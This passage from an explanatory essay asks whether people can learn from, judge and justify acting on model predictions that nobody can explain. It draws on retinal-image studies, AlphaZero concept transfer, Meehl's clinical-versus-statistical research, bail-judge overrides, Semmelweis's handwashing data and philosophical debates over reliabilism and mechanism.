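Photographs of the retina are a cleaner test of whether people can learn from a model, because researchers can check every prediction. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) describe a network that predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. They trained it on nearly 1.8 million photographs, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs differed by sex.

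Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues then reported an AUC of only 0.80 in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), using 135,667 photographs of a mixed group of eye patients. This lower figure still confirms that the difference exists, but suggests that it is harder to detect in ordinary clinics than in Poplin's data.

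A model by Korot, Pontikos and Liu correctly classified 85.4 percent of healthy eyes from another hospital, but only 69.4 percent of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. They concluded that the model probably relies on the fovea. That is a reasonable guess, though these diseases may also affect the rest of the photograph.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues looked for differences between men's and women's eyes that people could measure. They studied images that highlighted what influenced their own network's predictions and wrote down 14 possible differences. Nine appeared in a second set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in a third. For example, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the point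 where the optic nerve enters the eye. If all 14 ideas had been wrong, on average fewer than one would have passed a test at the usual threshold of 0.05 in the second set, and almost none would have passed in both the second and third sets.

They then taught these differences to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors were right about half the time, no better than guessing or than a comparison group of 31 people without expertise. Afterwards they were right about 66 percent of the time. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that the non-experts improved just as much. The doctors had apparently not learned these differences from years of looking at retinas, so they could not have relied on intuition to judge whether to believe the network.

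The training shows that people can see at least part of the network's pattern. But 66 percent is far below what networks achieve, and Ipek Oruç, who led the project, takes the gap to mean that there are more differences to find. The five her team found are descriptions and don't explain why men's retinal vessels would be longer.

### Chess ideas that resist description

Chess is a useful place to look for knowledge that only a machine has, because centuries of writing about the game provide a good record of what humans know, and a better idea should win more games. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play far better than any human without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract some of what it had learned and teach it to grandmasters.

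AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a list of weights, one for each number, that gives a position a score. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search ranked best with a worse line from the same search. They then looked for the simplest weights, those with the most zeros, that scored the best line higher at every move.

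Suppose the network used only three numbers, and that a position in the preferred line was (2, 1, 5) while its counterpart in the worse line was (2, 4, 3). The weights (0, 0, 1) would give scores of 5 and 3, so the concept might lie in the third number. But the weights (0, −1, 0) would give −1 and −4, which also scores the preferred position higher. The researchers therefore compared the preferred line with several worse ones to narrow the possibilities.

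This produced many concepts, most of them useless. To filter them, the researchers took, for each concept, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than games between human grandmasters did.

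Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
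| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move by its opponent, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen at once. The detour weakens the opponent's king enough that AlphaZero can later give up its queen and come out ahead.

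Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves in general. They doubt that this explains much, because players at that level look for such moves anyway. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also trained a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the copy improved much less. No grandmaster studied random positions for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the concepts themselves.

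Even the researchers struggle to say what the concepts are. They describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned them from examples, much as a doctor may learn to recognise a sick patient without being able to list the signs. People can therefore learn a machine's pattern and still be unable to explain it.

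### Choosing the right check

Each of these methods guards against only some errors. The table shows them applied to the finding that skin cancer predicts death from pneumonia.

| Check | Question for the skin cancer finding | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched data from the same source | Does it hold for patients whose records nobody has used yet? | Chance | Shortcuts and local habits |
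| Data from elsewhere | Does it hold in a country where doctors look for skin cancer in different patients? | Local shortcuts and habits | Habits that both places share, and confounders |
| Placebo outcome | Does skin cancer fail to predict deaths in road accidents? | Artefacts that affect all deaths, such as better record-keeping for cancer patients | Confounders specific to pneumonia |
| Morphing | None, because the feature already has a name. | Little, because morphing only suggests what to measure | Whether the visible change predicts anything in real cases |
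| Measuring the feature directly | Does it still predict death after allowing for age and outdoor work? | A quirk of one model, or a known predictor in disguise | Confounders that nobody measured |
| Teaching people | None, because doctors can already diagnose skin cancer. | A pattern that only a machine can detect | Why the pattern predicts |
| Examining the mechanism | Do treated patients' lungs respond differently to infection? | A story with no physical basis | Whether the effect is large enough to explain the deaths |
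| Randomised trial of an action | Do fewer patients die if the hospital monitors a random half more closely? | An action that doesn't help | Why skin cancer predicts death |

A check is most useful when it can rule out the most likely wrong explanation. For example, if some of the records came from a cancer clinic that kept better track of deaths, skin cancer would also seem to predict fatal road accidents. An analyst could check for that correlation in an afternoon.

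## How well do people judge predictions that contradict them?

Few people who receive a surprising prediction can run such checks before they have to act. A bail judge with a risk score or a doctor at a bedside must either follow the prediction or override it. Researchers have compared people with formulas for about a century, and they have found that people who override a formula usually do worse than if they had followed it. A minority do better, apparently because they have information the formula doesn't use.

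### Professor Glotz's broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what somebody will do. In clinical prediction, a specialist looks at the data and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula uses the same data to forecast whether a person will do something, based on how often similar people have done it.

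*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest comparison Meehl found between expert judgement and a statistical score. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men on parole in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job before. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also tested his score against two prison psychiatrists. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the score. Their predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the score. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

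Later reviews found the same pattern. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and people did in 6 to 16 percent, with little difference in the rest. More experienced specialists did no better against the formulas, and specialists did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews. A 2006 review of 48 predictions, which Recht also summarises, favoured formulas in 52 percent and people in 10 percent.

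Meehl knew that people can notice facts that a formula does not include. In his best-known example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, because he goes on nine Fridays in ten. Someone who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and put the chance near zero.

But Meehl insisted on counting how often such exceptions turn out to be right. Suppose a formula always predicts that Glotz will go out on Friday, and is right nine times in ten. An observer who changes some of those predictions to "no" improves on this record only if Glotz stays at home on more than half of the Fridays changed. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a feeling that he looked tired at lunch probably doesn't, even if tired people do go out a little less.

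Recht argues that once people agree to judge predictions by their average success, formulas win almost by definition. Take a group of people whose data are identical, and let q be the share of them for whom the outcome happens. Let p be the prediction for everybody in the group, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be its scores when the outcome happens and when it doesn't. The group's average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

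The best p therefore depends only on q and the scoring rule. Under a common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), and the best p is q. Predicting 0.9 for Glotz every Friday gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. An observer who switches between 0.8 and 1.0 on hunches unrelated to what Glotz does will have an average penalty of 0.10.

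This argument assumes that the person and the formula have the same data and that the future will resemble the past. The first assumption fails when the person knows about the broken leg and the formula doesn't include it, so the person can predict more accurately.

People who reject an unexplained predictor usually don't have any information that the model lacks. A doctor who ignores the weight a model gives to skin cancer because it seems odd hasn't noticed anything new about the patient, whereas a doctor who knew that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went to intensive care did have a fact missing from the model. So it helps to ask doctors who want to override a prediction what information they have that the model lacks.

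### Judges and shop staff

Some of the best evidence on real overrides comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied these hearings in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommends whether to release them before trial. The judge sees the scores and the recommendation before deciding, and by law may consider only those two risks.

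A judge might override the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could measure how misconduct rose as judges released more of the defendants below a given risk score, then extend that trend to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released them all.

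The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result.

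The better judges used the information on the score sheet much as the weaker judges did, and overrode the algorithm about as often. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also paid too much attention to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In Meehl's terms, they repeatedly treated something as a broken leg when it wasn't. The two groups didn't differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

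This algorithm was a simple points score based on factors such as age and past arrests, so the judges weren't reacting to a strange feature. The study measures how well people overrule a formula in a field they know. I expect them to do no better with a feature they know nothing about, but the study didn't test this.

Other studies of overrides have had mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite research on hiring in which managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse staff. They also cite a study which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

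People may also follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge may worry less about being blamed for a release that the algorithm recommended. If so, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that judges find the predictions convincing.

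Letting people see how a model works can make them less willing to follow it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brand Coach. Staff deciding how much stock to send to each shop received recommendations either from a model they could understand or from one they couldn't, and they followed the opaque model more often.

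According to MIT Sloan, one reason is that people who can see how an algorithm works may overestimate how well they understand it. Staff were also more likely to accept recommendations if respected colleagues had helped develop and test the algorithm. That is a sensible reason to trust a model if the colleagues tested it well. But the staff who couldn't find fault with the opaque model would have had just as much trouble finding a real fault, so they would probably have followed it even if it had learned an artefact.

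### What an explanation can and can't tell people

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) show in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* why people can't tell from an explanation alone whether a prediction is right. Developers usually derive explanations, such as a list of features with their weights, from the model's own rule for making predictions. These explanations can help people understand the model, but they contain no information about how cases relate to their true answers, so people can spot an error only if they already know something about that relationship. For example, an explanation could show a doctor that the model adds five percentage points for skin cancer, but the doctor couldn't judge whether five is right without some idea of how much skin cancer should add.

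The researchers also ran experiments in which they controlled the predictions and explanations that people saw. People agreed with a prediction more often when its explanation matched their intuitions, or when the researchers had removed the information on which those intuitions relied. This suggests that people may resist a nonintuitive feature, like skin cancer, less than a counterintuitive one, like asthma, because people who have no opinion about a feature may just go along with the model.

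*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 26 people thought aloud while using a model's predictions to judge people's incomes and classify short biographies. Participants overrode the model mainly because they already had a strong view of the answer, thought the features in the explanation shouldn't matter or should matter differently, or believed the model couldn't handle that sort of case.

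Explanations that listed how much each feature had contributed didn't improve people's decisions compared with having no AI help, and they led people to accept more wrong predictions. When participants instead saw two similar past cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each, they accepted fewer wrong predictions and did better than either the model or people working alone. The study had only 26 participants, most of whom had a lot of experience with machine learning, so these comparisons need a larger test.

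The result still fits the theory, because the true answers to past cases are information about f. A hospital could likewise show a doctor what happened to earlier pneumonia patients with and without skin cancer. Two patients would prove very little, and even 200 would not reveal an artefact that affected all their records, but they would give the doctor something besides the model to learn from.

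A familiar explanation can also make people more confident without giving them good reason to be. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment run in six European job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. An algorithm rated each newly unemployed person's risk of still being out of work after a year as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In three of the centres, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the algorithm's rating.

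Counsellors became relatively more confident when the list contained features that they already treated as strong causes of unemployment. But such a match is weak evidence that the rating is right, since the algorithm can use a familiar feature and still be wrong about the person. Wan and colleagues also point out that these lists are easy to misread. If a list includes being over 56, that means only that age raised the algorithm's rating, but a counsellor may take it to mean that age keeps people out of work. The list can also change when developers add a feature that is closely correlated with one already in the model. The researchers assigned whole centres rather than individual counsellors to see the lists, so differences between the six centres could have affected the results, although they think this is very unlikely.

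Being contradicted may be useful in itself. In *Correcting User Decisions Based on Incorrect Machine Learning Decisions*, Goldberg, Salnikov and colleagues (2024) had students name the artist in short song clips. The students then heard each clip again, saw a machine's answer and could change their own. In one test the machine was right about only two thirds of the songs, but the average accuracy of the 239 students rose from 77.5 to 83.1 percent. Goldberg and colleagues think the disagreement made students reconsider. They may be right, but no students heard the clips twice without seeing the machine's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from the second hearing. The machine could also have helped by supplying a name that a student had forgotten. Students who got everything right the first time averaged 97.1 percent the second time.

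### Chicago, wolves and snow

Some features look absurd to people who don't know how the data was collected. Models trained on a well-known set of hotel reviews treat the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review is fake. Myle Ott and colleagues created the set in 2011 by collecting real reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and paying people online to write fake ones about the same hotels. Someone who has never stayed at a hotel can't say much about its bathrooms or the noise from the lift, and may mention the city instead.

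This explanation is certainly right that the word was so useful only because all the hotels were in Chicago. It would be nearly worthless for spotting fake reviews of hotels in Boston. The part about bathrooms and lifts is a guess. If "Chicago" had been a sign of a real review instead, we could have explained that just as plausibly by saying that real guests like to write about their trip to the city, while people paid to praise a hotel write only about the hotel.

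The wolf and husky classifier, which relied on snow in the background, is another example. Selbst and Barocas argue that it is so convincing because people can recognise snow, know that it isn't part of a wolf, and can easily think of a reason for the mistake, which is that wolves tend to live in snowy places. They warn that this reason may not be true. In this case it wasn't, because Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who built the classifier in 2016 to test a method of explanation, had deliberately chosen training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't.

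Huskies pull sledges, so a link between snow and huskies is as easy to explain as one between snow and wolves, which is why Selbst and Barocas could mix up the two animals. An explanation that would work equally well for the opposite result is not evidence for either. One simple test is to show specialists a pattern with its direction reversed and see whether they can explain that too.

The explanations people come up with can still be useful because they suggest what to check, but it is a mistake to accept one just because it sounds good. If the guess about the reviews is right, fake ones will contain fewer details about rooms, which anybody can count. The guess about wolves could have led somebody to ask where the photographs came from, and they would then have learned the real reason.

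### Two ways to be wrong

People who rely on intuition can reject a surprising pattern that is real, or accept a spurious one because it comes with a good story. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout give an example of how strongly experts may resist a formula. The formula accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux, and predicted them better than expert tasters did. A journalist described the wine trade's reaction as "somewhere between violent and hysterical".

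Selbst and Barocas describe two default rules for patterns that nobody can explain. Under Caruana's approach to the pneumonia model, experts remove the patterns that are obviously wrong and keep the rest. Some legal scholars would instead keep only the patterns that obviously make sense, and require anyone who wants to use the others to justify them. The first rule lets in artefacts that don't look wrong, and the second throws out real discoveries. Neither rule tests whether a particular strange pattern is real.

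The two errors also differ in how easily people can discover them. A hospital that acts on a false pattern may find the wrong predictions in its records, but if it ignores a real one, the extra deaths among skin cancer patients will look like ordinary deaths from pneumonia, and nobody will have a reason to investigate. In bail decisions, the hidden error is detaining somebody who would have caused no trouble, because the judge never finds out what that person would have done.

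Hospitals can partly solve this problem by recording the model's prediction, the doctor's own estimate and what happened to the patient, including when the doctor overrides the model. This is the count that Meehl asked for. After a few hundred overrides, a hospital could see whether its doctors were finding real exceptions, like Meehl's broken leg, or just rejecting what they didn't understand. It would still have to allow for the effect of treatment on the outcomes.

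### Do the old results apply to new systems?

Most of these results come from formulas with a fixed set of features, but current systems can use much more of the information that people have. Recht notes that language models can process detailed electronic health records. If a nurse has recorded that Professor Glotz broke his leg, such a system may take it into account, whereas Meehl's formula had no variable for it. Specialists will then have fewer private facts that justify an override, although they can still see and hear things that nobody has written down.

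Better models also make overrides less likely to be right, even if people's judgement stays the same. Suppose a doctor answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, the doctor will be right in 63 percent of their disagreements (0.24 / 0.38). If the model improves to 95 percent, that share falls to 17 percent (0.04 / 0.23). In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people working with an AI system often do worse than the system would alone, and predicts that this gap will widen as AI advances.

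But the 95 percent has to hold for the cases at hand. Recht warns that statistical rules quickly become less accurate as the population changes, and that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades although they stop working well within years. A doctor who keeps disagreeing with an old score may be the first to notice that it no longer works well. A model with high average accuracy can also be usually wrong for some group of patients.

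Chess players have good reason to defer to a machine. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves knew how strong it was, and a game soon shows whether an idea works. A doctor who sees a strange prediction about one patient seldom has either advantage. Even a model with an excellent overall record may have been tested on very few similar patients, and the outcome may not show whether the prediction was right, since the patient may die of something else or survive because of the treatment.

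The experiments above used scores, lists of features and past cases, but newer systems can also produce fluent written explanations. If a language model can generate a plausible reason for any prediction, users no longer have to invent one, and they may find it harder to notice that nobody has tested that reason. Researchers could measure this by giving doctors equally fluent explanations for real patterns and for artefacts planted in the data, and counting how many of each the doctors accept.

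## Can a decision be justified without understanding?

A doctor may have a good reason to follow a prediction that nobody can explain if such predictions have usually been right. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a good record is often the best reason available in medicine. Other philosophers think that a good record isn't enough to justify a decision, but they disagree about what else is needed.

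### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) recounts London's main examples, which are drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it helps. London traces the idea to Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with only theory. Someone who has seen that chicken keeps people healthy can give useful advice, while someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean can't.

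London also argues that acting on plausible theories has often done harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Doctors later gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, and trials refuted the theory behind that treatment too. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

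Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of testing fail there. Companies drop some drugs because of cost or side effects, so these figures don't measure how many of the theories behind the drugs were false. But the developers had a reason to expect each drug to work, and such a reason is a poor substitute for a trial.

London concludes that hospitals should judge a predictive model by whether it performs well at a specific task, and use it only for that task, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He adds that patients suffer if a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it. That harm arises only if the understandable model is less accurate, and Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found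 no clear trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

### Handwashing in Vienna

The history of childbed fever, an infection that killed many women after childbirth, seems to support London. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one that trained medical students and one for midwives. Semmelweis, a doctor in the students' clinic, wrote that its death rate averaged three times that of the midwives' clinic over six years.

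The clinics took turns admitting women, usually for 24 hours at a time. The day a woman arrived therefore predicted her chance of survival, and nobody could explain why. James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* points out that this amounted to an accidental controlled trial, since the day of arrival, not the woman's health, determined which clinic she entered. The two clinics had 42,795 births and 2,977 deaths from 1840 to 1846, too many for chance to explain the difference in their death rates.

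A pregnant woman who knew these figures had good reason to prefer the midwives' clinic, whatever the cause. The hospital needed to know more, because it had to work out what to change to make the students' clinic safer.

Semmelweis noticed that the students came to the wards from dissecting corpses. According to *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as assistant*, he first blamed particles from the corpses, which he identified by their smell, and later any decaying organic matter. In about the middle of May 1847 he began requiring staff to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined patients. Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, gives the number of deaths in the last full year before the change and the first full year after it:

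| Year | Students' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 women (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 women (2.8%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 women (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 women (1.3%) |

The death rate also fell in the midwives' clinic, so handwashing may not explain the whole improvement in the students' clinic. If the rate in the students' clinic had fallen only in the same proportion, it would have been about 5.5 percent in 1848, and roughly 194 women would have died there instead of 45. By this estimate, handwashing still saved about 150 lives that year.

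*The Life of Ignác Semmelweis (1818-1865)* (1972) lists Semmelweis's chief, Professor Klein, his colleagues, the students and other staff among his opponents, and describes Klein as jealous. His colleagues also had a medical reason to resist, since many doctors attributed the fever to harmful air or an imbalance in the patient's body, and nobody had an accepted account of how invisible matter on a hand could cause it. Scientists did not establish that bacteria cause such infections until decades later. Accepting his theory would also have meant accepting that doctors had been killing their own patients.

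Semmelweis's colleagues gave far too much weight to the missing mechanism and too little to the deaths. But theory also helped, because Semmelweis tried chlorine on the basis of a theory that was close enough to the truth to lead him to a remedy. We also remember him because he was right. Plenty of doctors have been just as sure of remedies that did nothing, but Semmelweis had evidence from a large number of births and a comparison clinic down the corridor.

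### Is a predictor like a drug?

London's argument works for predictive models only if they resemble aspirin and lithium in the relevant ways. Buijsman objects that a treatment differs from the decision to use it. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, by pointing to trials and to earlier patients with similar symptoms. Other doctors can then check whether those reasons are good. He thinks London's own examples show why this matters, because surgeons who removed too much tissue did so for a bad reason, and people could discover that only if they knew the reason.

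A hospital can justify using a model by its test results if the tests are as good as those for a drug, but they usually aren't. A randomised trial shows whether giving a drug helps, whereas developers usually test a model on old records, which shows only whether it would have predicted what happened. The pneumonia models that treated asthma as a sign of low risk did well on such a test. London accepts this limitation and wants hospitals to compare models with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, so his argument supports far fewer models than are in use.

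Even a good trial tests the model as a whole, so it can miss harm caused by one feature. Suppose a hospital gives a pneumonia model to a random half of its doctors, and 27 fewer of their patients die. The model's weight on skin cancer might have caused three deaths while its other features prevented 30. A drug trial has less of this problem because it usually tests one substance.

A drug also stays the same after the trial. Aspirin tablets contain the same chemical in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly. The "skin cancer" entry a model receives depends on who examines patients' skin and how clerks code the diagnosis, and both can change in a month. The difference is one of degree, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and doctors often prescribe drugs to patients unlike those in the trials. But a model's good results go out of date sooner than a drug's, so a hospital has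 to keep checking them.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Some philosophers think that even good statistics are not enough to establish a cause. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argue that researchers in these fields base causal claims both on evidence that one thing makes another more or less probable and on evidence of a physical mechanism that connects them. As philosophers now usually discuss it, the thesis is that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the two things are correlated and that some mechanism can account for the correlation.

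Evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism can each make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation between skin cancer and death from pneumonia could come from a confounder. If researchers found that a skin cancer drug weakens the lungs' response to infection, a confounder would be a less likely explanation. But the lung finding alone wouldn't show that the drug raises the death rate, because the drug might also protect patients in some other way. Researchers would need the death rates to tell which effect is larger.

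The thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, but not detailed knowledge of it. Its defenders want doctors to consider studies of mechanisms alongside trials, and object that the usual rankings of medical evidence put those studies near the bottom.

Aspirin is a problem for the thesis. If randomised trials show that it relieves pain, most people would say that it causes the relief, even if nobody has studied how. A defender can answer that a good enough trial is itself evidence that some mechanism exists. But then requiring a mechanism adds nothing to requiring a good trial. The thesis is more convincing where researchers can't run a trial and have only records, as is usual with an unexplained predictor.

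Another objection is that people may apply the thesis too strictly. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) contrasts two stances among researchers who study the causes of disease. The "mechanistic stance" says they may infer a cause if and only if they have identified the mechanism, while the "black box stance" says they can and should infer causes without worrying about mechanisms. The chapter argues that the mechanistic stance is a bad method, as the example of Semmelweis's colleagues shows. Russo and Williamson's thesis is less strict than the mechanistic stance, but a doctor in 1847 could easily have used it to justify waiting.

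Evidence of mechanisms also depends on statistics more than it may seem. Researchers learn about a new mechanism by intervening in the body and seeing what usually follows, so they can make the same mistakes as in any other study. And when they have only a plausible story about a mechanism, they may be wrong in the same way as the surgeons who thought that removing more tissue must be safer.

The thesis applies only to causal claims, so it gives no reason to object to a surgeon who uses skin cancer only to predict which patients will die too soon to benefit from a new hip. Evidence of a mechanism would still help the surgeon judge where else the prediction will hold.

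### Trusting a reliable process

Under the simplest form of reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that usually leads to true beliefs. People don't have to know how the process works. For example, most of us can't say how we recognise a friend's face, but we are still justified in believing that the person is our friend.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a theory they call computational reliabilism to medical systems too complex for anyone to follow. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates how much chemotherapy a patient needs. If dose-AI is reliable, they argue, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose is right, even though nobody can trace the calculation. They say their theory "makes no attempts to solve" the opacity problem.

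This shifts the question to how anyone can tell that a system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers check the system's answers against known solutions and against experimental data.
- They test whether a result comes from a quirk of the model or from something more basic.
- They look at how well similar methods have worked in the past.
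- Experts judge the system and its results.

They suggest adding some insight into how the system works as a further indicator, but deny that it could be enough. If a second program described what dose-AI is doing, staff would need a reason to believe that program, and if they used a third to check it, they would need a reason to believe that one too. Buijsman answers that the chain can stop early, because people can check some descriptions directly. For example, a tool might report that dose-AI would have recommended a lower dose for a lighter patient. Anyone can check this by entering a lower weight and seeing whether the recommended dose falls.

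Both sides are discussing inscrutable models, but reliabilism applies equally to a simple rule that nobody can explain. Its weak point in that case is its reliance on expert judgement. Buijsman notes that a model that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail the theory's test even if it scored well, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. That result is sensible, but experts also rejected Semmelweis's findings, and they have no view at all on the skin cancer and pneumonia patterns. Expert judgement is therefore least helpful for the patterns that most need checking.

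A further difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is deciding which process has to be reliable. Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 92 percent of 950 pneumonia patients without skin cancer but only 50 percent of another 50 who have it, which is about 90 percent of all the patients. A doctor treating a patient with skin cancer could say that the prediction came from a process that is right 90 percent of the time, or from one that is right half the time. The lower figure is the relevant one here, but the doctor can use it only if somebody has tested the model on enough pneumonia patients with skin cancer.

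Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. They imagine a reliable system that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first. The choice depends on which harm is worse, and the system's accuracy doesn't settle that.

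People who defend opaque systems often add that human minds are opaque too. Peters (2024) makes this point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*. He describes a specialist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and defends the diagnosis by citing deposits in the brain, her training and her record of accurate diagnoses. She can't fully explain how her mind reached the diagnosis, but we trust her anyway. Peters argues that if trust required a full explanation of this kind, nobody could trust any scientist.

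Peters doesn't think accuracy is enough. He also wants experts to check a system and help design it, developers to keep monitoring it, and explanations of its results that are reasonably faithful to what it did. His specialist is in a stronger position than somebody with an unexplained predictor, though, because the deposits she points to are a known sign of Alzheimer's. If she pointed to a mark that nobody had connected with the disease, her colleagues would have only her training and record to go on, and they would want to know whether that record included any patients with the mark.

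### The missing link to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when people can't follow a model, the main obstacle to learning about the world from it is usually a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about, not the model's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is easy to understand. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. Whenever fewer than 30 percent of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board was segregated, which showed that mild preferences could produce segregation. Studying the rule more closely couldn't show whether real cities became segregated in this way. Researchers had to find out why real people move house, and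 years later some found limited evidence that such preferences play a part.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for patients like those in its training images, who were mostly white.

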